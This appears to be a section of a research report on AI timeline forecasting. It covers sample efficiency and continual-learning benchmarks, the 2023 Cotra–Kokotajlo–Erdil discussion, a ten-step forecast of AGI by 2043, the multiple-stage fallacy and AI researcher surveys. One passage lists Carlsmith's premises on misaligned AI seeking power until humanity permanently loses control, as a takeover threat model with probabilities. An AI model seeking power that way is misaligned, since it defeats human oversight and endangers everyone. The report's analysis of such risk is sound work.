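None of this requires retraining during the test. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with one graphics card and nine hours, without training any weights on the test games. The entry is built on a model with downloadable weights, and its agents try short sequences of actions and record confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files.

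AI can thus learn the rules of a simple, closed world in about as few steps as people do. ARC Prize notes that the games have deterministic rules and fixed goals, unlike most of the real world. Learning in few actions can also still be expensive. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, while the foundation estimates that the electricity a human brain uses costs less than a tenth of a cent per game.

### Data needed in training

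The amount of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computation that developers use for pre-training grows fourfold a year, according to Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They studied how much a developer could get out of a fixed amount of text if computation were unlimited. With 200 million tokens (words or parts of words), the usual methods of repeating the data and enlarging the model soon led to overfitting, in which the models fit the training text more closely but got worse at predicting new text.

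Kim and colleagues reduced the amount of data needed by penalising large parameter values about 30 times more strongly than is standard, and by training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Extrapolating their results to unlimited computation, they estimated that the two changes together could match the standard method with 5.17 times less data. The gain was larger when they continued training an existing model on mathematical text. Their method did better with 4 billion tokens than the default did with 73 billion, an improvement they put at 17.5 times.

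These are large gains for fairly simple changes, but the gap to human learning is much larger. A person hears and reads perhaps a few hundred million words by adulthood, while leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, very roughly 100,000 times as many. Closing that gap would take about seven fivefold gains in a row. The comparison is disputable, because a person also has years of sight and touch, and a brain that evolution has already shaped. Counting those inputs as data makes the gap much smaller.

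It is also uncertain whether the gains hold at full scale. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) studied models of 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. It found that the best settings for unlimited computation can require so many sequential training steps that the run takes too long however many chips the developer owns. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that simply repeating the same text is almost as good as using fresh text for up to four passes, after which the benefit falls off fast.

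### Learning after deployment

To measure continual learning, a researcher has to separate what a system learned on the job from what it could do on the first day. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, do this by running each system twice on the same series of tasks, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh every time. Their measure is

normalised gain = (reward with experience − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

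A system that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has achieved 25% of the possible gain. In one of the six domains, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names, and scores higher the fewer queries it needs. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the system has learned becomes false.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain, 25.4%, with the whole history of the task in its context. Dedicated memory systems did worse. The same model with a notepad gained 18.2%, and the most expensive system, which maintained a "playbook" of lessons, gained 8.6%. Asawa and colleagues often saw systems stick to an early wrong belief despite feedback that their answers were incorrect. They tested models from before the summer of 2026, so newer ones may well do better.

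*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026), a harder test, suggests that the problem remains. Agents work through professional assignments with five levels, each building on the ones before. The best system passed 47.7% of levels and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks. A fixed 75% chance of passing each level would give almost the same figures, 46% and 24%. The results therefore show no clear sign that experience from earlier levels helps with later ones, though such a benefit could be hidden if the later levels are harder.

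One advantage of stored memory over human experience is that it can be copied. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents with fixed parameters stored lessons from feedback, and these lessons remained useful when the researchers gave them to different models. An organisation could pass what one agent has learned to all the others.

### The 2023 exchange on transfer

*AI Timelines* records a three-hour written discussion in 2023 between Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI. Cotra's median estimate for when AI could do 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed then was 13 years away, Kokotajlo's was 4 and Erdil's was 40. Much of the discussion was about transfer, the ability to use learning from one area to learn quickly in a very different one.

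Cotra's example was that humans evolved to hunt antelope on the savannah but can run companies with the same brains. She thought language models had nothing like this ability and leaned slightly against their getting it within a decade. But she didn't think automating AI research required it. Developers could train a system directly on machine learning work until it had an instinct for coding, much as grizzly bears have an instinct for catching salmon. The system would have awkward gaps, and closing them would take larger models and a lot of tedious engineering, which is partly why she expected a longer wait than Kokotajlo did.

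Lack of transfer was one of Erdil's main reasons for doubting that AI would greatly speed up the economy or its own development. Kokotajlo agreed with Cotra that the first systems would be specialised, but he expected the engineering to go quickly. GPT-4 was already good at coding, and he found the abstract argument about learning less persuasive when he thought concretely about speeding up AI research. So the participants disagreed less about how well AI would learn than about how much it mattered. Evidence of strong transfer would have moved Cotra towards Kokotajlo's timeline and Erdil towards Cotra's, but Kokotajlo did not consider it a crux for himself.

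They also discussed a specific test, in which developers train an AI to learn new video games using only platformers, point-and-click adventures and visual novels, and then give it a first-person shooter. Erdil said he would probably move substantially towards the others' view if, by 2025, an AI played the shooter decently after about an hour of experience. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 come fairly close to this, though a year late. But the benchmark's games are much simpler than a shooter, and outsiders don't know how many similar games Astra had practised on. The results should therefore move someone with Erdil's 2023 views somewhat, but less than if an AI had passed the test he agreed to.

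Near the end, Kokotajlo sketched a path to superintelligence in 2026, and each participant estimated the probability of AGI by 2027 supposing each successive stage came true. At the third stage, a model plays board games and some video games decently on the first try. This raised Cotra's estimate from 37% to 50%, Kokotajlo's from 65% to 70% and Erdil's from 12% to 15%. At the fifth, AI does basically all the research at its own company. Erdil's estimate rose from 30% to 95% because he could hardly imagine such a system that was not already general. He added that he might barely change his estimate if the system could automate the research but not the other work of running an AI lab. His conditional probability at this stage depends almost entirely on whether a system can automate research without learning as flexibly as people do.

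In comments from early 2025, Cotra said her timeline had shortened substantially, and Erdil cut his median from 40 years to 30. Cotra had seen AI agents improve at tasks lasting a few hours almost twice as fast as she expected, and Erdil mentioned revenue in particular. Neither gave better transfer as the reason for the change.

### Whether automated AI research needs it

In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that he was unimpressed by most claims about the limits of current methods, since deep learning had overcome one supposed limit after another for ten years. He made an exception for claims about data efficiency and continual learning, which he found the most plausible. He would not be surprised if AI had covered only a small part of the distance to human level in either, but he also thought it plausible that human level was a few years away in both.

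But he doubted that AI needs either one to automate AI research. An AI company could train much larger versions of current systems on longer and far more varied practice tasks. It could make up for poor data efficiency by learning from all of its deployed agents at once, since a thousand agents that each learn a hundred times more slowly than a person still learn faster together than one person. Huge file systems, regular parameter updates and quickly built practice tasks could stand in for continual learning. Once research was largely automated, the AIs would find the missing methods themselves.

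Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*. They gave five leading AI agents series of related machine learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each, and compared agents that kept their files and history with agents that started afresh. After a quarter of the time, the agents with experience led by 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead. On short problems, an agent without experience can mostly catch up by working a little longer, which fits Kokotajlo's view. But half an hour is enough to try many solutions to a small problem, whereas a months-long research programme offers fewer chances to start again.

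The opposing argument is that AI research itself requires small-sample learning. The informative experiments at the frontier are large training runs, and a company can afford only a few of them. If there is only enough computing power for five runs, a thousand agents still have only five results to learn from. A good researcher draws the right lesson from those five, and this kind of small-sample learning is the hardest to replace with more data. New methods also create situations that no earlier practice task covered. On this view, an AI that could replace the best researchers would have to learn about as efficiently as they do, and could then learn most other jobs quickly too.

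If AI makes 90% of research work almost instantaneous and people do the other 10% at their old speed, research goes at most ten times faster. The tasks left to people are likely to be the ones with little data to learn from. This argument is serious only for full automation, because a tenfold speed-up would already be enormous.

Whether AI can learn efficiently from few examples affects takeoff as well as the timeline. A system that can do so could learn a new field from the material a human trainee uses, and its copies could share what each of them learned. Otherwise, developers have to collect data or build practice tasks for each new field, and AI spreads from research to other work only as fast as they can do this. The causation may also run the other way, since Kokotajlo and Cotra both expected that automating research would soon produce efficient learning.

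### Wording a question that can be resolved

"Human-level sample efficiency" can refer to several abilities, so people asked only whether AI will reach it by 2030 will answer different questions. The table gives a possible wording of the question for each ability.

| Ability | Question, to resolve at the end of 2029 | What the rules must exclude |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Has an AI system needed no more actions than the median first-time human player on 90% of levels, in games first published after its release? | Practice on the same games, and a harness chosen after seeing the results |
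| Training data efficiency | Has anyone trained a model on 100 million tokens that predicts unseen text as well as the standard 2025 method does with 10 billion? | Text or predictions from a model that saw more data |
| Continual learning | Has an AI system that started a six-month job alongside newly hired professionals matched their median performance by the end, with no more feedback than they had? | Skill it had on the first day, and lessons pooled from other copies |

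The figure of 100 million tokens comes from the slowrun benchmark. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* describes this benchmark, which fixes the text but allows almost unlimited computation. For the continual learning question, the organisers would also need to run a copy of the system that starts afresh each day, as Asawa and colleagues do. Otherwise, a system that was excellent from the outset would pass without learning anything. The job question is the most expensive to run, but it is closest to what Kokotajlo and his critics disagree about. A 2023 forecast multiplies the probabilities of ten steps, one of which is AI that learns faster than humans, and the probability of that step depends just as much on the wording.

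### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster gives human-level sample efficiency by 2030 a probability of 0.4, with one fixed definition. Full automation of AI research by 2032 has a probability of 0.7 if that happens and 0.3 if it doesn't. A takeoff of less than a year, whenever it begins, has a probability of 0.6 if it happens and 0.2 if it doesn't. These numbers are only illustrative. The law of total probability gives

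P(automation by 2032) = 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46

P(takeoff under a year) = 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36

If the two outcomes are independent once sample efficiency is known, the probability of both is

0.4 × 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.168 + 0.036 = 0.204

Multiplying the separate totals gives 0.46 × 0.36, or 0.166, for the chance of full automation by 2032 and a fast takeoff, which is almost a fifth too low. The forecaster would also put the chance of late automation followed by a slower takeoff at 35% instead of 38%. If full automation does arrive by 2032, the forecaster should raise the probability of a fast takeoff from 36% to 44%, because early automation is evidence that AI has become an efficient learner.

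The difference between the two joint probabilities is

0.4 × 0.6 × (0.7 − 0.3) × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.038

The first bracket is the effect of sample efficiency on automation, and the second is its effect on takeoff. If Kokotajlo is right that automation doesn't need sample efficiency, the first bracket is close to zero, and sample efficiency no longer links the two forecasts, however much it matters for takeoff. If his critics are right, and automation without sample efficiency has a probability of only 0.1, the joint probability is 18%, while the product of the two total probabilities is 12%.

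Confusing the definitions can cause a larger error than ignoring the dependence. A forecaster thinking of Astra's game results might give human-level sample efficiency a probability of 0.95 but keep the other probabilities, which were meant for a system that learns a job as people do. The joint probability is then 40%, about twice the correct figure.

The calculation also assumes that sample efficiency is the only link between automation and takeoff. Kokotajlo suggests that a later start could mean a faster takeoff, because more computing power will have built up. This would make early automation and a fast takeoff less likely to occur together. Suppose the overall chance of a fast takeoff is still 0.6 with efficient learning and 0.2 without it, but falls to 0.5 and 0.1 if automation comes by 2032. The joint probability is then 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 15.8%, slightly less than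 if the forecaster treated the two as independent.

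## Multiplying ten steps: the 2023 forecast of less than 1%

How fast AI can learn is also one of ten steps in a forecast far lower than most. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023) multiplied the probabilities of the ten steps and got 0.4%. They wrote it for an Open Philanthropy essay contest whose judges put the probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. Neither author was a sceptic about AI. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK. Sanders, who has a doctorate in applied physics and has won several prizes in forecasting tournaments, worked at OpenAI.

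Part of the gap comes from a demanding definition of AGI. The contest defined it as AI that can learn nearly all economically valuable tasks and do them at roughly human cost. The paper interpreted this as AI already working on a large scale by the deadline, for less than $25 an hour, with robot bodies for physical jobs. An AI as clever as any person that costs $1,000 an hour would not count. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a discussion of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sanders said the forecast would have been higher for AI that doubles the size of the world economy. The forecasters also think AGI as they define it is rather likely by 2100.

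### The ten steps

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| AI that learns faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.67% |
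| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% | 0.40% |

The five technical steps multiply to 1.1%, and the five obstacles reduce that to about 0.4%. Most of the individual figures look moderate, and ten steps at 58% each would give the same product. The steps would have to be 79% each for a total of 10%, and 93% each for a total of 50%.

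The forecast includes a learning step because people acquire most skills through years of practice, with each attempt building on the last. An AI chef that learned this way would have to wait for each soufflé to bake before trying the next. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that if AI had to learn every profession like this, algorithms from the 2030s would produce AI chemists and lawyers decades too late. To avoid this delay, developers would need simulations, huge records of people at work, or many copies of the AI practising in parallel.

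The lowest figure, for running costs, is based on an estimate of the brain's computation. The authors estimate that a brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's figure. They treat each neuron as a small network and assume that it computes about a hundred times a second even when it does not fire. With the chips of 2023, that much computation would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour, so reaching $25 an hour requires a fall of about five orders of magnitude. They expect better chips to provide one or two of these. The rest would have to come from AI that needs far less computation than a brain. For the amount AI will need, they give equal probability to ten ranges, from under 1/10,000 of a brain to over 10,000 brains. The combinations of chip improvement and computation needed that cost less than $25 an hour add up to 16%. Because the grid is coarse, combinations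 that cost exactly $25 hold another 10% of the probability, and counting them as successes would raise the step to 26%.

### How the authors conditioned the steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that a framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds". They considered whether they had overlooked parallel routes or mistakenly used unconditional probabilities, and concluded that they had done neither. They said the steps are generic enough to cover many kinds of AI, and that several of the probabilities would be quite different without the condition that AI is on course to succeed. Under that condition, they expect the world to build chip factories and power plants much faster than today, and chips to be much cheaper.

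The conditioning also lowers some of the later probabilities. Governments are more likely to regulate an AI that threatens people's jobs, and a rival country might attack one that is close to AGI. The forecast puts the chance of a severe war in such a world at 40%, and the chance that the war would delay AGI past the deadline at 75%, which gives the 30% risk in the table.

They handled dependence best within the step for chips and electricity. They estimated a 51% chance of making enough chips and a 57% chance of building enough power plants. Because an AI that needs few chips also needs little power, they paired low chip needs with low power needs and high with high, calculated the chance of success in each case, and averaged the results. This gave 46%, whereas multiplying the two estimates would give 29%.

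They did not do the same between the steps. For most steps the paper gives no unconditional probability, so a reader can't tell how much the authors adjusted each figure, or whether they adjusted it enough.

### What success at one step implies for the next

In the forum discussion, a critic whom Sanders addresses as Paul asked what the 60% for algorithms measured. Sanders answered that it was the chance of algorithms that can learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computation. That definition already covers much of the next two steps. An algorithm that learns a job in a realistic time already meets most of the requirements of the learning step. The paper says that the missing algorithms will involve massive progress in sample efficiency and massive parallel training, which are also its proposed solutions to slow learning. The learning step then adds mainly the risk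 that feedback from the physical world comes too slowly. Sanders considers this a serious bottleneck and points to self-driving cars, whose developers spent billions collecting such feedback.

"Realistic computation" also has implications for running costs. If it rules out any AI that needs more computation than a brain, half of the forecast's ten ranges drop out, the other half become twice as likely, and the step's probability rises from 16% to 31%.

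Running costs are also linked to chip production. At the paper's prices, an AI workforce that needed 100 million wafers (the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips) would cost about $110 per hour of labour in chips alone, and one that needed a billion would cost about $1,100. Either would already have failed the $25 test. Yet three of the seven cases in the production step require 100 million wafers or more, and the paper gives these cases almost no chance of success. Their wafer counts are so high because they include training. The calculation behind the 16% covers only the cost of running the AI, but the paper describes the result as the chance that "cheap AGI can be trained". If the 16% does include training, the production step counts the same failures again, and removing those three cases raises its probability from 46% to 79%.

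The paper estimated that a robot body lasting 20,000 hours could cost up to about $200,000, and that the world would need some 40 million a year. Success at the earlier steps would supply cheap engineers to design the robots and good software to control them. The critic added that how good the bodies must be depends on the AI, since a very capable one could manage with existing hardware. Sanders replied, with good reason, that plenty of people would steer a robot remotely for a dollar an hour, but hardly any employer hires them, which suggests that bodies as well as minds were a limit in 2023. Factories also take time to build, and Tesla needed 13 years to get from its first car to a million a year. So the probability of the robot step should go up, but not to 100%.

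The critic's broader complaint was that many of the steps are not strictly necessary. He compared the method to asking whether the sum of five normally distributed quantities will be above its average, and answering 1/2⁵, or 3%, on the grounds that each of the five has to be above its own average. The right answer is 50%, since a high value for one can make up for a low value for another. Better algorithms can make up for expensive chips in the same way. Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer had multiplied conditional probabilities, but this does not answer the objection. In the example, multiplying conditional probabilities correctly gives a 3% chance that all five quantities are above average, but the sum can be above average even when some of the five are not.

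Both sides said they disagreed most about how fast AI will improve itself. If AI automates research well before 2043, it speeds up work on algorithms, chips and robots at the same time. Sanders accepted that the conditional probabilities would look "too low and too independent" to someone who expects this.

The steps also depend on each other through the date AGI arrives. Sanders called the learning step "heavily entangled" with the date of the algorithms, because an AGI from 2038 would have only about four years to train. An early arrival also leaves time to recover from a war. Suppose early and late arrival are equally likely. In the early case, AI learns in time with probability 70% and gets past all five obstacles with probability 66%. In the late case, both probabilities are 10%. The averages are 40% and 38%, as in the paper, and their product is 15%. But the chance of both is 0.5 ×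 0.7 × 0.66 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 24%. Someone who assumes the learning step succeeded should therefore put the chance of getting past the obstacles at 59% rather than 38%. The effect is smaller if, as the paper forecasts, any success comes in the last five years before the deadline, when even a short delay would mean missing it.

The middle column of the next table applies the stronger links between the technical steps and leaves the obstacles unchanged. The 80% figures for learning and robots are judgements.

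| Step | Authors, 2023 | Stronger links | Stronger links and 2026 evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 60% | 60% | 85% |
| Fast learning | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Running costs | 16% | 31% | 51% |
| Robots | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Chips and electricity | 46% | 79% | 79% |
| Regulation | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Delay by AI | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| War | 70% | 70% | 75% |
| Pandemics | 90% | 90% | 92% |
| Depression | 95% | 95% | 96% |
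| **Product** | **0.4%** | **3.5%** | **9%** |

Stronger links multiply the forecast by about nine but don't bring it into the judges' range. The rest of the disagreement is about the size of the individual probabilities and whether all ten steps are necessary.

### The steps on 2026 evidence

The paper put the chance of inventing the necessary algorithms at only 60%, citing slow progress in walking robots, simulated worms, self-driving cars and radiology, and the unreliability of GPT-4. Since then, driverless taxis have begun to carry paying passengers in several American cities, and GPT-6 Astra has learned unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people do. An estimate of 85% or more now seems reasonable.

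Developers have trained AI to do much professional computer work without decades of sequential practice, so the main worry in the 2023 forecast has not come true for that kind of work. But AI agents still learn poorly on the job, as the tests of continual learning show, and physical skills remain harder for them to learn.

The cost of current systems is informative because $25 buys very little computation by the paper's standards. At the paper's price of $2.50 an hour, it rents ten of the best chips of 2023 for an hour. Together they deliver about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, a ten-thousandth of the paper's lowest estimate for the brain. Newer chips raise that figure somewhat. AI now routinely does an hour's worth of a programmer's work for less than $25, which is evidence that at least this kind of work needs far less computation than a brain performs. If the paper's three lowest ranges are equally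 likely and the others are ruled out, the step's probability is 51%. The step could still fail for the hardest tasks, since Astra's near-perfect run on those games cost thousands of dollars.

Chip production has grown faster than the paper considered likely. The paper called growth of 50% a year in Nvidia's data-centre revenue "blistering". That revenue then rose from $15 billion in the financial year ending in January 2023 to $115 billion two years later, although higher prices explain part of the increase. Robots are further behind. Some humanoid models now cost less than $20,000, but production is far below 40 million a year.

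Three and a half of the forecast's twenty years have passed without a war, pandemic or depression derailing AI. If these risks are spread evenly over time, this only slightly raises the probability of avoiding each one, as in the table. The chance of deliberate slowing is as uncertain as it was in 2023.

The resulting 9% is rough, and it would be higher if it included the links between steps through arrival dates and automated research. The forecast outcome also requires robots and mass deployment, so the 9% does not contradict forecasts that put the Automated Coder around 2030.

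### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky had described the general problem in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, written during the American primaries of 2016. His main example was an August 2015 article in which the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, which multiplies to 1.6%, and published an overall chance of 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four stages and still had to win enough delegates and win the convention. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing both, compared with 74% on prediction markets. Trump won the nomination that summer.

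Yudkowsky did not think a low forecast in 2015 was crazy, and one surprise can't refute a forecast of 2%. The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence of a mistake, because 74% is what Silver should have given the last two stages if he had imagined Trump passing the first four. He had probably imagined Trump as he was in August 2015 trying to win delegates, not a candidate who had already won a string of primaries.

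A single common cause can produce most of the gap. Suppose Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate, with an 80% chance of passing each stage, or a weak one, with a 20% chance. Each stage on its own still has a 50% probability, but the chance of passing all six is 13%, and after four successes the chance of passing the last two is 64%.

Yudkowsky describes other errors besides failing to condition. One is including steps that aren't required, because the outcome can happen without them. He did not think this second error mattered much in Silver's case, but it is the critic's main objection to the AGI forecast.

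The remaining error is a reluctance to write down high probabilities. If ten steps each have a true probability of 95%, all ten succeed 60% of the time. A forecaster who thinks 95% sounds overconfident and writes 85% for each step gets 20%. Yudkowsky thinks that people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to this, and that anyone who wants a low answer can keep adding steps. Sanders said that forecasts above 60% for algorithms were "completely reasonable", but that he and Allyn-Feuer struggled to justify anything near 100%. Their paper also says it is hard to be more than 80% confident that war won't delay AGI. Such caution is sensible for a single forecast, but someone who never goes above 80% can't give ten steps a combined probability above 11%, whatever the evidence.

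### Is the method at fault?

Several commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected to the word "fallacy". The chain rule is valid, so an error in the product must come from the probabilities or the choice of steps. One commenter complained that people can use the name to dismiss an argument merely because it has stages. Another recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgement Project, a large forecasting tournament, used the method all the time.

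They were partly defending Jeff Kaufman, whom Yudkowsky had criticised for splitting the success of cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, into a long list of things that could go wrong. Kaufman replied that he had not made these errors. One commenter tested this against Kaufman's estimates, which implied a chance of about 3% that someone would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that happened, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make nearly all of the later problems less likely. To condition properly, Kaufman would have had to reason this way about roughly thirty events.

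The chain rule is valid, as its defenders say, but Yudkowsky is right that people find it hard to supply the inputs. A forecaster can compare the product with a direct estimate of the whole. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders found that their product was much lower than their intuitive estimate, and they changed their minds to match the product. They could instead have taken the gap as a sign that some of the ten probabilities were too low. This report later covers experiments on whether splitting makes forecasts more accurate on average.

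The same habits produce the opposite error when a forecaster lists alternative routes to an outcome. With ten independent routes at 2% each, the chance that at least one works is 18%, but a forecaster who is reluctant to go below 10% for any route gets 65%. If the routes share a bottleneck, the true figure is lower than 18%. Both errors can occur in one calculation. The AGI forecast treats avoiding each of five obstacles as a step that must go well, but the obstacles are also five routes to failure, with a combined probability of 62%. They overlap, since a war over Taiwan could cause a depression, so a forecaster who has assumed there is no such war should then consider a depression less likely.

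### Conditional premises and correlated errors

Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI shows that conditioning on the earlier steps does not remove every kind of dependence. His six premises, each conditional on the ones before, were

- by 2070, developers can build AI that plans and acts with advanced abilities (65%)
- they have strong incentives to do so (80%)
- aligned systems, which don't seek power in unintended ways, are much harder to build than misaligned but attractive ones (40%)
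- some misaligned systems seek power and do great damage (65%)
- this grows until humanity has permanently lost control (40%)
- the loss of control is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. He can multiply the six probabilities even though the premises depend on each other, because each probability is conditional on the earlier premises. But his errors can still be correlated. If he is generally too optimistic about how well institutions cope with danger, several of the six figures will be too low at once. If each figure should be multiplied by 1.1, the product should be 77% higher.

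Reviewers of his report gave their own estimates for the premises, and 13 of the 15 correlations between pairs of premises were positive. This is weak evidence because there were only about ten reviewers, but it is what we would expect if people tend to be optimistic or pessimistic across all the questions.

### Drawing the steps independently

Such correlations became much more important in Alex Bates's 2022 essay *Dissolving AI Risk*. Bates surveyed 42 readers of three online forums about a version of Carlsmith's premises that assumed the invention of AGI. For each question, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random. It then multiplied the answers, and repeated the whole process 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and Bates summarised all the products with a headline risk of 1.6%. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method in 2018 to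 argue that the absence of visible alien civilisations is not surprising.

A single low answer can make a product tiny, and high answers to the other questions can't offset it, because no probability exceeds 100%. This is why so many of the products were small. The headline figure of 1.6% also depends on how Bates averaged the products. Bates took the geometric mean of the odds, which gives great weight to very small values. The simple average of the same products was 9.6%.

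For example, if two worlds are equally likely, and the risk of catastrophe is 20% in one and 0.1% in the other, the law of total probability gives a 10% chance of catastrophe. The geometric mean of the odds gives 1.6%. Commenters pointed out that someone who has to bet on the outcome should use 10%. Bates replied that there are good reasons to use the geometric mean when combining different people's forecasts, but that the spread of the results mattered more than any average.

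Picking each answer from a different respondent also separates answers that share one person's general optimism or pessimism. For example, if one respondent gives 90% to all six premises and another gives 30%, their own totals are 53% and 0.07%, which average 27%. Mixing their answers at random gives an average product of 0.6⁶, or 5%. Mixing is right if each premise is a separate matter on which either respondent could be correct, but each person's answers should stay together if one of them has a better picture of the world.

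When a commenter suggested checking this in the survey data, Bates published the results.

| | Geometric mean of the odds | Simple average |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed across respondents | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| Each respondent's answers kept together | 2.3% | 17.3% |

The choice of average changes the result by a factor of six to eight. Keeping each person's answers together has a smaller effect, raising the simple average by 80%.

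Bates had conceded in the essay that the method is "incredibly brittle" when the inputs are correlated, but gave several reasons for treating them as independent. Nobody had made a strong theoretical case that particular premises were correlated. The survey answers were more correlated than chance would explain, but mostly because of the question about how hard alignment is. Most of the pattern remained when Bates merged the six premises into four. An error of about 50% also did not seem decisive for estimates that were uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

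The last argument reasonably supports the claim that many of the products are small, but it is weaker for the risk itself, since a funder could make different decisions at 9.6% and 17.3%. Merging premises isn't a full solution either, because the computer still draws the remaining four independently. A mistaken assumption shared by all respondents would also bias every row of the table, however the computer combines their answers.

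## Surveys in which answers to linked questions conflict

Bates could keep each respondent's answers together because the same people answered every question. In the best-known survey of AI researchers, different people answered two closely linked questions, and their forecasts differ by 69 years in the wrong direction. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, forecasters' answers about the inputs to AI progress are hard to reconcile with their answers about the outcome.

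### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016. According to its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the organisers wrote to around 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues for the 2023 wave, and 2,778 replied. The organisers paid respondents and kept the invitation vague so that people with strong views on AI risk would not be especially likely to take part. To keep the survey short, they gave most questions to only a random part of the sample.

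Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 1,714 respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked 774 others about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern feasibility rather than adoption. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reaches 50% in 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and in 2116 for full automation of labor.

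If occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Averaging can't explain the reversal, because if each researcher's probabilities obeyed this rule, the averages would too. The definitions of tasks and occupations account for very little of the gap. Grace and colleagues note that the relationship between the two is debatable. For instance, a job may also involve coordinating its tasks, but coordinating is itself a task.

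The questions also differed in that only the one about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. This could explain the later date for occupations only if researchers thought a disruption very likely. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), the averaged forecast for occupations reaches only 20% in 2051, when the forecast for tasks is already above 50%. The chance for occupations should be at least 50% times the chance of no disruption, so for it to be as low as 20%, the chance of a disruption would have to be at least 60%.

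A more likely cause is what respondents had just been thinking about. Before estimating when all occupations would be automated, they estimated this for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about surgeons will probably give a later date than someone who has only read the words "every task". The later date is not necessarily better, because it depends on picking the right hard cases. The jobs respondents named were most often in computer and mathematical work, where AI has since advanced especially fast.

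Grace and colleagues also suspect that some people read the occupation question as a question about adoption, or considered physical work only when answering that question. They don't know which explanation is right, but the gap was more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022 as well. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* objects that anyone who accepts both dates has to believe that people will have AI that is better than they are at everything, including AI research, and then leave it mostly unused for generations.

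The forecasts for individual tasks don't fit the forecast for all tasks either. Respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as a Millennium Prize problem, but only 24 years to master all tasks. Between the 2022 and 2023 waves, the expected date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier, but the dates for 32 individual tasks moved by only one year on average. Respondents seem to have answered each question from a separate impression, without basing their overall forecasts on their forecasts for individual tasks.

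### Years or probabilities

Half of the respondents gave the probability of reaching each milestone within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The other half gave the number of years they thought it would take for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching it. A consistent forecaster would describe the same curve either way. But for machines outperforming people at every task, the date with a 50% chance was 34 years away with fixed years and 17 years away with fixed probabilities. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved in the year ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

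The effect is visible in the raw answers, before any fitting of curves. These are the medians that Adamczewski gives.

| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance (fixed probabilities) | Chance within 20 years (fixed years) |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 | 30% |
| Every occupation | 70 | 2% |

Some respondents gave the year by which they thought the job of retail salesperson had a 50% chance of being automated, and about 85% of them chose 2043 or earlier. Others gave the probability that the job would be automated by 2043. Their median was 50%, so about half of them put the chance at 50% or lower.

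Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate. The answers may differ partly because respondents take the numbers in a question as a guide to what a normal answer looks like. Asking about 10, 20 and 50 years may make 50 years seem a reasonable wait, while asking about probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% presupposes that the milestone will become likely at some point.

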